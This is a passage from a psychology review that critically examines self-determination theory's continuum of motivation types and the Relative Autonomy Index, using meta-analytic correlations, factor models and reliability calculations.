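A model with two general factors, which divides motivation into two groups instead of arranging it along one line, can also fit well. Alamer (2021), in *Construct Validation of Self-Determination Theory in Second Language Scale*, asked 266 Saudi undergraduates why they were learning English, and used one general factor for autonomous motivation and another for controlled motivation. The CFI was excellent, at .96, but he didn't test a version with a single general factor, so his result doesn't show that two are better. The factor for controlled motivation was also weak, with loadings from .01 to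 .36 for the introjected items.

Defenders of bifactor-ESEM generally accept that good fit isn't enough. Howard and colleagues and Litalien and colleagues both say that researchers should also compare the loadings with the theory. They prefer the bifactor model to a higher-order model, in which the general factor affects items only through the types. A higher-order model forces the ratio of general to specific variance to be the same for every item of a type, and there is little reason to expect that. Defenders can also point out that adding a general factor doesn't guarantee a good fit, since the bifactor model without cross-loadings had more parameters than the confirmatory model but fitted worse in all three samples.

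Their best argument is the order of the loadings. The rotation produces a general factor but doesn't force its loadings to follow the continuum, and in Gunnell and Gaudreau's data they did not follow it. The employees' loadings are therefore evidence of order, but they are not independent of the simplex evidence because both come from the same correlations. Types that correlate strongly with the autonomous items tend to have high general loadings.

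Cross-loadings also explain much of the correlation between items of different types. Among the undergraduates, identified and external items correlated at about .37 on average, as estimated from the correlation between their factors and the reliability of the subscales. The general loadings account for only about .10 of the .37, so the rest must come from factors that are supposed to be specific to one type.

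### The semi-radex

Howard and colleagues wanted a structure that included both the order and the distinct types, so they returned to Guttman's work. Besides the simplex, he had described the circumplex, in which variables differ only in kind, and the radex, in which they differ in both kind and degree.

Howard and colleagues propose half a radex, a semicircle divided into wedges, one for each type of motivation. The wedges run from amotivation at one end to intrinsic motivation at the other, and a wedge's position along the arc shows how self-determined that type is. Each wedge is also a dimension of its own, so a student can score high or low on introjection regardless of her overall self-determination. The researchers reject a full circle because the two ends would meet and every type would have a direct opposite, and SDT has no such opposites.

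Howard and colleagues recommend bifactor-ESEM for measuring this structure, with the general factor representing degree and the specific factors representing kind. The semi-radex describes the evidence reasonably well, but they designed it to fit results already known, including the failure of the Rasch model and the semicircle in multidimensional scaling. It doesn't specify how far apart the types should be or how large the specific factors should be. They also say that if amotivation does not belong on the continuum, researchers can remove it and let the other types fill the semicircle. Allowing such changes reduces the number of findings that could contradict the structure.

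Two kinds of findings could still bear on whether the continuum is one ordered dimension. One would be a general factor whose loadings were repeatedly out of order across several questionnaires with carefully worded items. The students' introjected and identified items already come close to this, but on only one questionnaire. The other would be a type of regulation whose items had nothing further in common once the general factor was removed. Bureau and Guay cite a study of police officers in training in which the items for identified regulation had an average loading of zero on their own specific factor. If that happened regularly, identified regulation would differ from the other types only in degree.

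Howard and colleagues suggest a different test, which is to record people's reasons when they decide to act. They think a single reason behind each decision would favour the simplex, and a mixture would favour the semi-radex. The test would show how reasons combine within a person, but not whether the types of motivation differ in kind. Even if someone acted only from guilt in the morning and only from enjoyment in the afternoon, guilt and enjoyment could still have different causes and effects.

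A more direct test is whether the model separates the degree of autonomy from the kind of motivation. If the general factor captures all the autonomy in people's answers, the effects of the specific factors have no reason to follow the continuum. Among Litalien and colleagues' undergraduates, they mostly followed it. The coefficients for anxiety and physical symptoms were −.14 for the pleasure of learning, −.13 for identified regulation, .11 for introjected, .15 for external and .35 for amotivation. The exceptions were the other two kinds of intrinsic motivation, whose coefficients were near zero. Litalien and colleagues had predicted this pattern and took it as support for the theory. But it also suggests that some of the difference in autonomy remains in the specific factors, which would be expected if the general factor partly measures how much motivation students have.

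## Introjection, integration, amotivation and intrinsic motivation

In the bifactor models, introjected items usually loaded positively on the general factor, although self-determination theory (SDT) classes introjected regulation as controlled. The positions of three other types on the continuum are also doubtful. Integrated regulation is hard to distinguish from identified regulation, amotivation may not be a degree of autonomy at all, and intrinsic motivation doesn't come from internalization.

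### Introjection

In the 2017 meta-analysis, introjected regulation correlated about as strongly with identified regulation (.60) as with external regulation (.56). Howard and colleagues conclude that introjected regulation mixes self-determination and control, and they advise against combining it with external regulation into one "controlled motivation" score. The correlations differ by questionnaire. On the second version of the Behavioral Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire, introjected regulation correlated more strongly with identified regulation (.64) than with external regulation (.39). On the Behavioral Regulation in Sport Questionnaire, it correlated much more strongly with external regulation (.67) than with identified regulation (.23).

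These correlations show which reasons occur in the same people, which is not quite the same as how autonomous each reason is. If the chemistry student thinks nursing matters, she has more to be ashamed of when she skips revision, and the shame can still feel like pressure. The exercise questionnaire's introjected items are about guilt and shame, and people who value exercise are probably the most likely to feel ashamed of missing a session. But if a defender of the theory argues that the correlations are a poor guide to the autonomy of introjection, the same objection applies to the other types, because the simplex evidence consists of the same kind of correlations.

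SDT calls introjection controlled because of how it defines control. Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan (2012) describe autonomous behaviour as self-endorsed and congruent with a person's values and interests. They count any force that feels alien to the self as control, including conditions that people impose on their own self-esteem. By this definition, a student who revises to feel proud is controlled, because her good opinion of herself depends on the result. The psychologist Crocker calls such conditions "contingencies of self-worth". She argues that people who pursue self-esteem get emotional benefits when they succeed, but suffer serious harm that shows only later. That would explain how seeking pride can be both pleasant and controlling.

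Assor, Vansteenkiste and Kaplan (2009) conclude in *Identified Versus Introjected Approach and Introjected Avoidance Motivations* that the avoidance of shame can't by itself explain introjection's poor record. In their two studies of school and sport, 1,222 children and adolescents distinguished between acting to gain self-worth (approach) and acting to avoid losing it (avoidance). Avoidance went with worse feelings and performance than approach did, but identified motivation had a much better pattern of results than either. Strong approach introjection brought no benefit even to those who also had strong identified motivation.

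This is good evidence that pride is not simply a form of identification, but weaker evidence that pride is controlled, because a motive can be less beneficial than another without being less autonomous.

Sheldon and colleagues placed pride (positive introjection) nearer the autonomous end than shame (negative introjection), but in their four samples shame's position depends heavily on the question. The table gives correlations with external and identified regulation.

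| Sample and question | Shame, external | Shame, identified | Pride, external | Pride, identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, choosing a major | .79 | −.31 | .14 | .24 |
| Russia, choosing a major | .62 | −.12 | .21 | .31 |
| Missouri, going to class | .29 | .50 | .30 | .49 |
| Russia, going to class | .51 | .43 | .26 | .64 |

Among students who explained their choice of major, shame correlated positively with external regulation and negatively with identified regulation. Among Missouri students who explained why they went to class, it correlated more with identified regulation. Few students choose a major out of shame, and those who do may well have parents pushing them. Missing a class is more common, and a student who cares about her degree can easily feel guilty about it. Pride was closer to identified than to external regulation in all four samples.

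Sheldon and colleagues also gave the students two scales from the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a questionnaire by Weinstein and colleagues about how people act in general. One measures self-congruence, the sense that one's actions express one's own values. The other measures susceptibility to control, the tendency to act under pressure. These scales come closer to testing autonomy directly. Averaged over the four samples, their correlations with the types are:

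| Type | Self-congruence | Susceptibility to control |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | .24 | −.07 |
| Identified | .33 | −.09 |
| Positive introjection | .22 | .21 |
| Negative introjection | .03 | .35 |
| External | −.13 | .35 |
| Amotivation | −.28 | .29 |

Pride correlates with both, which fits Howard and colleagues' description of introjection as a mixture. Shame fits the label "controlled" better, although some of the susceptibility items ask about avoiding shame, and this similar wording probably raises its correlation with susceptibility. A general tendency to agree with items could also raise the correlations for pride, but it wouldn't explain why identified regulation, which students endorsed at least as strongly, has no such correlation with susceptibility. Classing all introjection as controlled therefore groups pride with shame, when only shame clearly belongs in that category.

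### Integrated regulation

Integrated regulation correlates .913 with identified regulation and .818 with intrinsic motivation in the pooled data. The first correlation means that integrated and identified regulation share about 83% of their variance. The two are also hard to distinguish by their correlations with other types of motivation, because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The interval for the correlation with intrinsic motivation is .756 to .865 for integrated regulation and .826 to .878 for identified regulation, and the intervals for introjected and external regulation overlap too. Only the intervals for amotivation do not overlap, and those correlations are in the reverse of the order the continuum predicts.

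Howard and colleagues say that integrated regulation "may not have a place on the continuum." They suggest either removing it from the theory or finding new ways to define and measure it. Sheldon and colleagues had already left it out of their questionnaire, citing a growing consensus that it is very hard to measure and of questionable validity.

*Measuring health workers' motivation composition* (Lohmann, Souares and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar problem among 1,142 nurses and midwives in Burkina Faso. The best-fitting model combined identified and integrated regulation in one factor, so it treats "Because being a health worker is a fundamental part of who I am" and "Because my work is extremely important for my patients" as measures of the same thing. But that model also split external regulation into social and economic reasons, which may be why it fit better than a model with SDT's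 five types. The final factor also contains only one item about identity, so integration was unlikely to appear as a separate factor.

Other researchers have tried to write better items. Wilson and colleagues added an integrated subscale to the exercise questionnaire in 2006, and Mallett and colleagues added one to the Sport Motivation Scale in 2007. Across studies of exercise, integrated and identified regulation still correlate .93. The 2008 Behavioral Regulation in Sport Questionnaire separates the two better. On it, integrated regulation correlates .86 with identified regulation and .84 with intrinsic motivation, while those two correlate only .71 with each other. This places integrated regulation between them, as in SDT.

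A blend of the other two would also fall between them. If one simply averaged the identified and intrinsic scores (after giving them equal spread), the average would correlate

(1 + .71) / √(2 + 2 × .71) = .92

with each. An athlete may agree that her sport is "an opportunity to just be who I am" because she both enjoys it and values it. The correlations of .86 and .84 are about what one would expect from an imperfect measure of that combination, so they don't show that integration is a type of its own.

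The correlation between identified and integrated regulation also varies widely around the pooled figure. Howard and colleagues' estimate of the spread implies that it lies between about .54 and .99 in two-thirds of populations, so the two types are evidently quite distinct in some groups. The study of eating among New Zealand women also suggests a distinction, because integrated regulation predicted body mass index and binge eating beyond what the general factor explained. These findings make it premature to drop integrated regulation as a type, though they don't establish that the extra information is about integration.

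A deeper problem with the items is that they ask about one activity at a time, whereas integration is a relation between several commitments. *A Meta-Analysis of Perceived Locus of Causality* (Chatzisarantis, Hagger and colleagues, 2003) defines integrated regulation as identifications that a person has brought into line with the other behaviours and roles in her life. It ranks integrated regulation above identified regulation because an identification may still conflict with values she already holds.

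Two nurses might both say that nursing is a fundamental part of who they are. One has happily arranged the rest of her life around it, while the other is just as devoted to her children and feels that she betrays them with every night shift. Their answers about nursing could be identical, because an item about identity measures how central an activity is to a person, not whether it conflicts with other central activities. If integration items measure centrality, their high correlation with identified regulation is to be expected, since people tend to build their identity around things they consider important.

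The item doesn't ask people to consider anything besides nursing. Some would notice such conflicts anyway, and the second nurse might then hesitate to call nursing part of herself. A better test would ask each person about several of her main activities and how far each supports or obstructs the others. Researchers could then check whether coherence predicts anything that the importance of each activity doesn't. Until someone measures integration in something like this way, the .913 is strong evidence against the existing subscales but much weaker evidence against the idea of integration.

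### Amotivation

Amotivation was in the expected place in Chatzisarantis and colleagues' correlations, although they suggested leaving it off the continuum. It correlated .53 with external regulation, .14 with introjected, −.15 with identified and −.27 with intrinsic motivation for stimulation (the form with the most data). The problem was in their path model, which fitted well but fitted better with direct negative links from amotivation to identified regulation (−.24) and from external regulation to intrinsic motivation (−.20). Such links count against the product rule, which SDT doesn't need, but they are a poor reason to remove a type that is in the right order.

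Howard and colleagues tentatively recommend keeping amotivation. On their one-dimensional map, it lies about as far beyond external regulation as external regulation lies beyond introjected regulation. They also cite their earlier research on motivation profiles, in which amotivation was the dominant feature for 13% to 27% of employees. The profile research shows that the concept is useful for describing people, but that doesn't mean it belongs on the continuum.

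The even spacing on the map also depends on averaging very different results. The next table gives amotivation's correlations with its supposed neighbour and with the type at the opposite end of the continuum.

| Questionnaire | With external | With intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale | .27 | −.40 |
| Academic Motivation Scale | −.17 | −.46 |
| Self-Regulation Questionnaire (physical education) | .75 | −.67 |
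| Behavioral Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire, version 2 | .53 | −.49 |
| Behavioral Regulation in Sport Questionnaire | .83 | −.54 |

Amotivation consistently correlates negatively with enjoyment. Its correlation with external regulation ranges from slightly negative to positive and nearly as strong as the correlation between identified and integrated regulation. The negative figure probably reflects the Academic Motivation Scale's items on salary and prestige, since a student who wants those has some reason to study. Even so, amotivation's distance from the autonomous end is much more reliable than its position next to external regulation.

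Whether amotivation belongs on the continuum is partly a conceptual question. Sheldon and colleagues put it below external regulation because someone who acts for a reward at least has a stable, conscious intention, which an amotivated person lacks. But autonomy describes how an intention arises, so it may be undefined for a person with no intention, just as a student who took no exams has no average mark rather than an average of zero.

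That objection isn't decisive here, because the amotivation scores in Sheldon and colleagues' data come from people who do act. They are students who are attending class or pursuing a major and agree with statements such as "I used to know why, but I don't anymore," so it makes sense to ask how far their actions feel like their own. Amotivation also had the most negative correlation with self-congruence, at −.28, against −.13 for external regulation. This supports placing amotivation at the bottom of the continuum, and it doesn't depend on how amotivation correlates with the other subscales.

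But it supports that place only for amotivation that comes from lacking reasons. Sheldon and colleagues' four items are all about having lost one's reasons or never having known them. None covers feeling incapable, which is another cause of amotivation in SDT. A student who badly wants to be a nurse but has given up on chemistry because she feels incapable of it might reject all four statements.

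Other amotivation items can measure something closer to autonomy. An employee might agree with "I do little because I don't think this work is worth putting efforts into", from the work scale, because she feels helpless. She might also agree because she has thought about the work, judged it pointless and decided to save her energy. That refusal follows from her own values, so it would be odd to rank it below obedience. Amotivation fits reasonably well at the low end of the continuum when it means drifting through an activity without knowing why, but inability and considered refusal have no obvious place on it.

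### Intrinsic motivation

Chatzisarantis and colleagues describe intrinsic motivation and internalization as separate processes. If they are, placing intrinsic motivation at the top of the continuum requires a reason to think that enjoying an activity is more autonomous than fully endorsing it.

Sheldon and colleagues illustrate identified motivation with changing a baby's nappy. A parent might do it willingly because she wants her child healthy and comfortable, but get no pleasure from it. She would give the top rating to an item about importance and the bottom rating to an item about fun. If changing nappies also fits everything else she cares about, her motivation is integrated. On the six-type line, she still ranks below someone doing a crossword because it's fun.

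It is hard to say what autonomy she lacks. Nobody is making her do it, and she doesn't have to overcome guilt or push herself. Sheldon and colleagues say that in identified motivation there is "full internal assent to doing the behavior", but they rank it below intrinsic motivation, arguing that such behaviour may not be enjoyable for its own sake and so still feels partly caused from outside. This doesn't follow, because an unpleasant task can feel entirely like one's own doing, and parents often feel that way about caring for a child.

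A defender of the continuum could reply that the parent acts for an outcome. She would stop changing nappies if the baby stopped needing them, whereas the person with the crossword does it for its own sake. That is the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation. It is also a difference in autonomy only if depending on an outcome makes an action less one's own, which conflicts with SDT's classification of identified regulation as autonomous.

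Enjoyment can also occur without endorsement. Someone who plays a game on his phone until three in the morning may find it great fun and wish he didn't do it. He could truthfully say he plays "because it's fun", but he would hardly say that the habit expresses his values. Weinstein and colleagues define autonomous behaviour as congruent with both values and interests. The parent's behaviour is congruent only with values and the player's only with interests, so the definition gives no ground for ranking the player higher.

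Enjoyment doesn't rank higher in the data either. On average, self-congruence correlated .33 with identified regulation and .24 with intrinsic motivation. The gap comes entirely from the Missouri students who explained why they went to class. In the other three samples together, both correlations average .30. If intrinsic motivation were the purest case of acting from the self, its correlation should have been higher, at least on average.

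Intrinsic and identified motivation usually look alike because people tend to choose activities that they both enjoy and value. Scores for the two correlated .77 and .80 among students explaining their choice of major, but only .30 among the Missouri students explaining their attendance. A student picks her major partly because it interests her, but then has to attend the dull lectures along with the good ones. The nappy case therefore resembles most of the situations for which SDT needed the idea of internalization.

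The items also blur the distinction, since a person can want to do something because they value it or because they enjoy it. When Sheldon and colleagues grouped their initial items by similarity, two they had written for identified regulation, "personally satisfying" and "want to", ended up with the items about enjoyment.

Dividing intrinsic motivation into subtypes doesn't place it more clearly at the top of the continuum. When Howard and colleagues mapped intrinsic motivation for learning, accomplishment and stimulation separately on a line, identified regulation fell between learning and accomplishment. Howard, Chong and Bureau (2020) pooled 78 student samples in *The tripartite model of intrinsic motivation in education* and found that learning and accomplishment were largely redundant, while stimulation was somewhat distinct.

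Intrinsic motivation may still deserve its own scale. In *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 344 samples, intrinsic motivation was related to success and well-being, while identified regulation was particularly closely related to persistence. The two motives could differ in this way even if neither were more autonomous than the other.

### The order without the disputed types

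Without integrated regulation, amotivation and intrinsic motivation, three types remain on the line: external, introjected and identified regulation. Chatzisarantis and colleagues' figures fit this order easily, with correlations of .10 between external and identified regulation, .45 between external and introjected, and .55 between introjected and identified. The later meta-analysis also fits, as do four of the five questionnaires in the table above, all but the Academic Motivation Scale. Removing introjected regulation too would leave only external and identified regulation, and any two points can form a line.

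Splitting introjection into shame and pride works better than removing it. The order becomes external, shame, pride, identified. Sheldon and colleagues' four samples allow 24 comparisons between a nearer and a farther type, and 22 go in the predicted direction. The two exceptions, both among Missouri students explaining why they went to class, miss by .01. Self-congruence also rises at each step, from −.13 for external to .03 for shame, .22 for pride and .33 for identified.

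This shorter order covers the extrinsic reasons that the concept of internalization was meant to rank, from pressure by others to personal conviction. Its four-step form is less certain than the order of the original three because the evidence for it comes from students answering two questions about university.

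## The Relative Autonomy Index and what one score loses

For the four types on Ryan and Connell's school questionnaire, the formula for the Relative Autonomy Index (RAI) is

RAI = 2(intrinsic) + identified − introjected − 2(external)

Each term is the person's average rating on that subscale. With ratings from 1 to 7, the index runs from −18 to 18.

The continuum gives the order of the weights, but the formula also needs a zero point and distances between the weights, which SDT doesn't specify. The formula puts zero between introjected and identified regulation, and its weights let one point of external regulation cancel one point of intrinsic motivation or two points of identified regulation. Howard, Gagné and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Empirical Comparison of Motivation Scoring Methods*, call the weights "relatively arbitrary" and say that nobody has published evidence for them.

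Wendy Grolnick and Richard Ryan used the index in a 1987 study of children's learning, although Howard and colleagues credit it to the pair's 1989 article on parents. Researchers have since changed the formula to fit the types of motivation their questionnaires cover.

### Formulas in use

Three studies from 2026 show the variety. Marcinko, Kurtovic and Babic Cikes (2026), in *The Mediation Effect of Eudaimonic Well-Being*, asked 486 Croatian students to name three personal goals and rate one reason of each type for each goal. They applied the formula above to each goal and added the results. Their table gives the possible range of the total as −36 to 36, but this leaves out the double weights, which would make it −54 to 54.

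Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of perceived busyness on nostalgic consumption intention*, used the same weights for 142 Chinese adults. They adapted their items from the Situational Motivation Scale, a short questionnaire about a person's current activity. Fonseca, Tipoe and Ganotice (2026), in *Comparing the outcomes of the technology‐enhanced learning of sectional anatomy*, used an adapted version of this scale with medical students in Hong Kong. It covers amotivation but not introjected regulation, so they moved external regulation up a place and weighted amotivation −2.

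The change affects what a score means. Suppose a student rates external reasons 7 and every other type 1. She scores −12 on the formula Huang and colleagues used and −6 on the one Fonseca and colleagues used, although scores on both can range from −18 to 18.

Sheldon and colleagues, who split introjection into pride and shame, tried two further versions:

| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| Four types, weighted | 2(intrinsic) + identified − introjected − 2(external) |
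| Four types, unweighted | intrinsic + identified − introjected − external |
| No introjection | 2(intrinsic) + identified − external − 2(amotivation) |
| Six types, weighted | 3(intrinsic) + 2(identified) + pride − shame − 2(external) − 3(amotivation) |
| Six types, unweighted | intrinsic + identified + pride − shame − external − amotivation |

Acting out of pride raises a person's score on the six-type versions but lowers it on the four-type versions, where pride counts as introjection.

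The size of the weights matters much less than which types the formula includes. In Sheldon and colleagues' four student samples, the weighted and unweighted six-type scores correlated between .97 and .99, and their correlations with measures of well-being and autonomy never differed by more than .04. The two four-type formulas would also correlate .99 in the pooled data from the 2017 meta-analysis. Sheldon and colleagues prefer the unweighted score because it needs fewer assumptions, which seems right. Because the weighted and unweighted scores make nearly identical predictions, the weighted score's success is not evidence for its weights.

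### Different people with the same score

These six students each rated their reasons for studying from 1 to 7.

| Student | Intrinsic | Identified | Introjected | External | RAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Four students can all score 0 on the Relative Autonomy Index even though a teacher would probably want to treat them differently. Student A has strong reasons of every kind to study, while student B has almost none. Student C loves the subject and is under heavy pressure from her parents. Student D finds the subject dull but thinks it important, and is ashamed when she neglects it.

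Students E and F both score 4 on the weighted formula. Student E is like the chemistry student who wants to be a nurse and doesn't much enjoy chemistry. Student F enjoys the subject, sees little use in it and feels some pressure. On the unweighted formula, E scores 4 and F scores 2. If F enjoyed the subject one point more, she would score higher than E on the weighted formula (6 to 4) but lower on the unweighted one (3 to 4). So a correlation of .99 across a large group doesn't guarantee that both formulas rank any two people in the same order.

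A defender of the index could say that the difference between A and B mostly reflects how people use rating scales. Some people agree with nearly everything, and subtraction usefully removes the effect of that habit. But in the pooled data on these four types, the weighted index correlates only .24 with the larger of the two main components, which looked like amount of motivation, and .97 with the smaller, which followed the continuum. The index therefore mostly leaves out the largest difference between people's answers, which is a loss to the extent that this difference reflects real motivation.

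Sheldon and colleagues used each student's average rating across the six subscales as a second predictor alongside the index. The average added little to the prediction of life satisfaction, but students with higher averages also reported acting under pressure more often, with coefficients from .21 to .36. These results are hard to interpret because people who agree with everything would also agree with items about pressure, and an average that includes amotivation is a poor measure of how motivated someone is.

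The index still partly depends on how strongly people answer. A student who rates intrinsic and identified reasons 5 and the other two types 3 scores 6. Another who rates the same pairs 7 and 1 scores 18. Both favor autonomous reasons in the same pattern, but the second gives more extreme ratings. Sheldon and colleagues separated the direction of each student's answers from their strength, using positions on the circle described earlier. Their index correlated with strength in all four samples, from .29 to .71, and they suggest that it may combine autonomy with a tendency to give extreme answers, in which case the score isn't purely a position on a line.

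### Errors in a difference

A common statistical objection is that scores made by subtraction are unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than random error. When two scores correlate positively, subtracting one from the other removes some of the real variation they share but not their random errors.

Suppose a researcher subtracts a controlled score from an autonomous one. Both have a variance of 1, their reliabilities are ρ₁ and ρ₂, and they correlate r. The variance of the difference is 2 − 2r, and the part of it that isn't error is ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 2r. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

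reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − r) / (1 − r)

If both scores have a reliability of .80 and correlate .40, their difference has a reliability of only .67. If they correlate −.30, their difference has a reliability of .85, which is higher than that of either score alone.

Sheldon and colleagues reply that subtracting controlled subscales is much like reverse-scoring a negatively worded item. A happiness questionnaire, for example, can reasonably subtract points for "I often feel miserable" because misery and happiness are opposed. The comparison therefore holds only to the extent that autonomous and controlled reasons are opposed, and the strength of that opposition varies a great deal.

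The reliability of the unweighted six-type index can be worked out from the figures that Sheldon and colleagues published for their subscales:

| Sample and question | Subscales | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, choosing a major | .68 to .91 | .95 |
| Russia, choosing a major | .74 to .94 | .93 |
| Missouri, going to class | .61 to .87 | .75 |
| Russia, going to class | .63 to .89 | .87 |

Subtracting the controlled subscales from the autonomous ones does no harm when the index measures why students chose their major. Students who chose out of interest rarely reported much pressure, so the controlled subscales behave like reverse-scored items. But among the Missouri students explaining why they went to class, those who reported more enjoyment also reported slightly more external pressure, and the index is less reliable than some of its subscales.

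The index also does well in Huang and colleagues' data, where intrinsic motivation and external regulation correlated −.68. Its reliability there works out at about .93, while the subscales range from .70 to .90. Huang and colleagues thought the correlations among the types supported combining them. They saw the weak positive correlation between identified and introjected regulation (.17) as a possible effect of East Asian culture, in which personal meaning and duty to others often go together. But the pooled correlation is much higher (.60), so their figure is unusually low.

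Such strong opposition is unusual. In the pooled data, the sum of the two autonomous types correlates about .29 with the sum of the two controlled types, so people with more reasons of their own tend to report slightly more pressure as well. The reply about reverse-scoring is therefore weak in a typical sample, and subtraction will reduce reliability somewhat.

Low reliability can also come simply from using a single item for each type of reason. This is the main reason for it in Marcinko and colleagues' data. They report a reliability of .59 for their 12 items with the controlling ones reversed, and call this a serious problem. Their autonomous and controlling totals correlated only .07, so subtracting one from the other can't have lowered reliability much. If the answers about the three goals are treated as repeated measurements, each total has a reliability of about .6 and the unweighted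 difference about .55.

### What the separate types add

Even a perfectly reliable index could omit something important. When researchers use it to predict an outcome, they assume that

outcome = 2b(intrinsic) + b(identified) − b(introjected) − 2b(external)

plus a constant and error. The data determine only b. If researchers enter the four types separately, the data determine four coefficients, and one can check whether they follow the pattern 2, 1, −1, −2. If only a person's position on the continuum mattered, and the index measured it properly, the separate types would add nothing to the prediction.

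Sheldon and colleagues ran a test of this kind in each of their four samples on five outcomes: life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, acting on one's own values, and susceptibility to control. They entered the index and the average rating first, then the interaction of the two, and finally the six subscales. The first step explained between 3.8% and 24.1% of the variation. The subscales added between 0.4% and 7.7%, and 10 of the 20 increases were statistically significant. Sheldon and colleagues describe the additions as relatively small and the index as a useful summary of a person's autonomy.

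Howard and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion from six samples: 621 Belgian workers, 210 Australian volunteers, 941 Canadian high school students, American students asked about exercise, Greek pupils asked about physical education, and Canadian athletes. They calculated the index from factor scores, which partly correct for measurement error, so that poor reliability wouldn't count against the index. They then compared how well each scoring method predicted outcomes such as burnout, grades and vitality.

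| Scoring method | Average variation explained | Compared with separate types |
|---|---|---|
| Separate types (confirmatory factor analysis) | 18.8% | 100% |
| Separate types with cross-loadings | 18.1% | 94% |
| General factor and specific factors | 20.3% | 101% |
| Autonomous and controlled factors | 14.3% | 75% |
| Relative Autonomy Index | 13.4% | 66% |

The last column averages the comparisons within samples, so it doesn't exactly match the ratios of the averages. The index was also less consistent than the other methods. Among the high school students, it was one of the best predictors of grades and the worst predictor of engagement.

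The two studies disagree more in their conclusions than in their results. Averaged over all 20 analyses, Sheldon and colleagues' first step explained 11.3% of the variation and all the steps together explained 16.1%. The first step therefore explained 70% as much as the full model, close to the 66% that Howard and colleagues found. A reader could see the difference between the first step and the full model as a small addition or as a loss of about a third. The index without the average rating explained less than the first step, about 8.5% of the variation.

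Part of the gap in both studies arises by chance because the subscales add extra predictors. In samples of the size that Sheldon and colleagues had, adding the subscales would raise the explained variation by about 1.6 percentage points on average through chance, and the observed average increase was 3.7 points. Howard and colleagues compared their methods on criteria that penalize extra predictors, and the result was inconclusive because separate types, the two-factor model and the index each performed best in some samples.

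The comparison may also have put the index at a disadvantage. The formula Howard and colleagues print has no term for amotivation, which five of their six questionnaires measured. If they used that formula, some of the missing third comes from leaving out amotivation rather than from adding up the other types. Some loss surely remains, but 66% shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the index.

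Entering the types separately makes it hard to distinguish the contributions of identified regulation and intrinsic motivation, which correlate .85 in the pooled data. With just those two as predictors, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about 3.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Coefficients can even have the wrong sign. Howard and colleagues recommend relative weights analysis, which divides the explained variation among correlated predictors.

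### Outcomes that follow the index

For general well-being, the types line up well. These are the average correlations across Sheldon and colleagues' four samples:

| | Life satisfaction | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | .19 | .25 | −.13 |
| Identified | .17 | .24 | −.16 |
| Pride | .05 | .14 | .00 |
| Shame | −.08 | .03 | .20 |
| External | −.14 | −.07 | .23 |
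| Amotivation | −.21 | −.17 | .20 |
| Unweighted index | .25 | .24 | −.30 |

The correlations rise or fall almost steadily along the continuum, and the index predicts life satisfaction and negative feelings better than any single type of motivation does. So a researcher who wants to know whether students with more autonomous reasons are generally more satisfied loses little by using one score.

Reviews of exercise research show a similar pattern. *Exercise, physical activity, and self-determination theory*, a systematic review, counts how often each type of motivation predicted outcomes related to exercise. The index had a positive link in 7 of 8 results in one set of counts and 10 of 12 in another. For introjected regulation, only 30% or 52% of results were positive, depending on the set, and most of the rest showed no clear link. External regulation never had a positive link. The index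 therefore has a good but short record, and these counts don't measure how strong the links were.

### Outcomes that don't

The index subtracts introjection, yet introjection had a negative link with exercise in only about 5% of the same exercise results. *Self-Determination Theory Applied to Health Contexts* (Ng, Ntoumanis and colleagues, 2012) combined 184 data sets from health care and health promotion. According to Howard and colleagues' summary, introjection went with more health behaviour and more positive feelings, while external regulation went with fewer positive feelings. They also note that introjection goes with burnout and anxiety. Someone who exercises to avoid guilt may well exercise more and feel worse, and a fixed weight of −1 can't represent both effects.

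The largest analysis in education, *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, which covers 223,209 students and 26 outcomes, found a similar split. Introjected regulation was associated with more persistence but also with more signs of ill-being. External regulation was associated with lower well-being and had no link with persistence or performance. No single set of weights can therefore suit both outcomes, because predicting persistence would mean adding introjection and ignoring external regulation, while predicting well-being would mean subtracting both.

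Identified regulation gets half the weight of intrinsic motivation in the index, although it is closely linked with persistence. In Howard and colleagues' samples, identified regulation appeared to be a more important predictor of students' grades and athletes' life satisfaction than intrinsic motivation. They also cite earlier research in which it mattered at least as much for doing one's job well and for voting. This makes sense, since people have to do many worthwhile things whether or not they enjoy them.

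The effects of a type of regulation can also change over time. Howard and colleagues describe a study by Pelletier and colleagues in which introjected regulation predicted which competitive swimmers kept going over one year, but not over two. External regulation made no clear difference over one year but predicted dropping out over two. An index would have combined the short-lived benefit of introjected regulation with the delayed harm of external regulation.

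Autonomy-supportive teaching allows a more exact test. If it were related to pupils' reasons only through the index, its correlation with each type would equal the type's correlation with the index times the teaching's correlation with the index. A meta-analysis by Lochbaum and Jean-Noel in physical education, which Ryan and colleagues summarize, puts the teaching's correlation with the index at .42. The types' correlations with the index can be calculated from the pooled table, which gives these expected values:

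| Type | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | .31 | .54 |
| Identified | .20 | .50 |
| Introjected | −.10 | .20 |
| External | −.30 | −.15 |

The expected values are rough, because the pooled table covers every area of life and corrects for measurement error. But the observed values are all higher, and the value for introjection is positive when it was expected to be negative. Pupils whose teachers support their autonomy report more enjoyment and conviction, but also somewhat more guilt and pride. Intrinsic and identified regulation each correlate more strongly with autonomy support than the index does, so combining the types has weakened the correlation.

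The observed correlations still follow the order of the continuum, but the formula's zero point is wrong because it puts introjection on the negative side. The order of the types can therefore be correct even if the index combines them in the wrong way.

### One score for two effects

The loss is clearest when autonomous and controlled reasons affect different things. Marcinko and colleagues measured how students felt about their three goals and how often they had physical complaints such as headaches and insomnia.

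| | Positive feelings | Negative feelings | Physical complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous reasons | .44 | −.07 | .00 |
| Controlling reasons | −.07 | .43 | .12 |
| Index | .32 | −.39 | −.12 |

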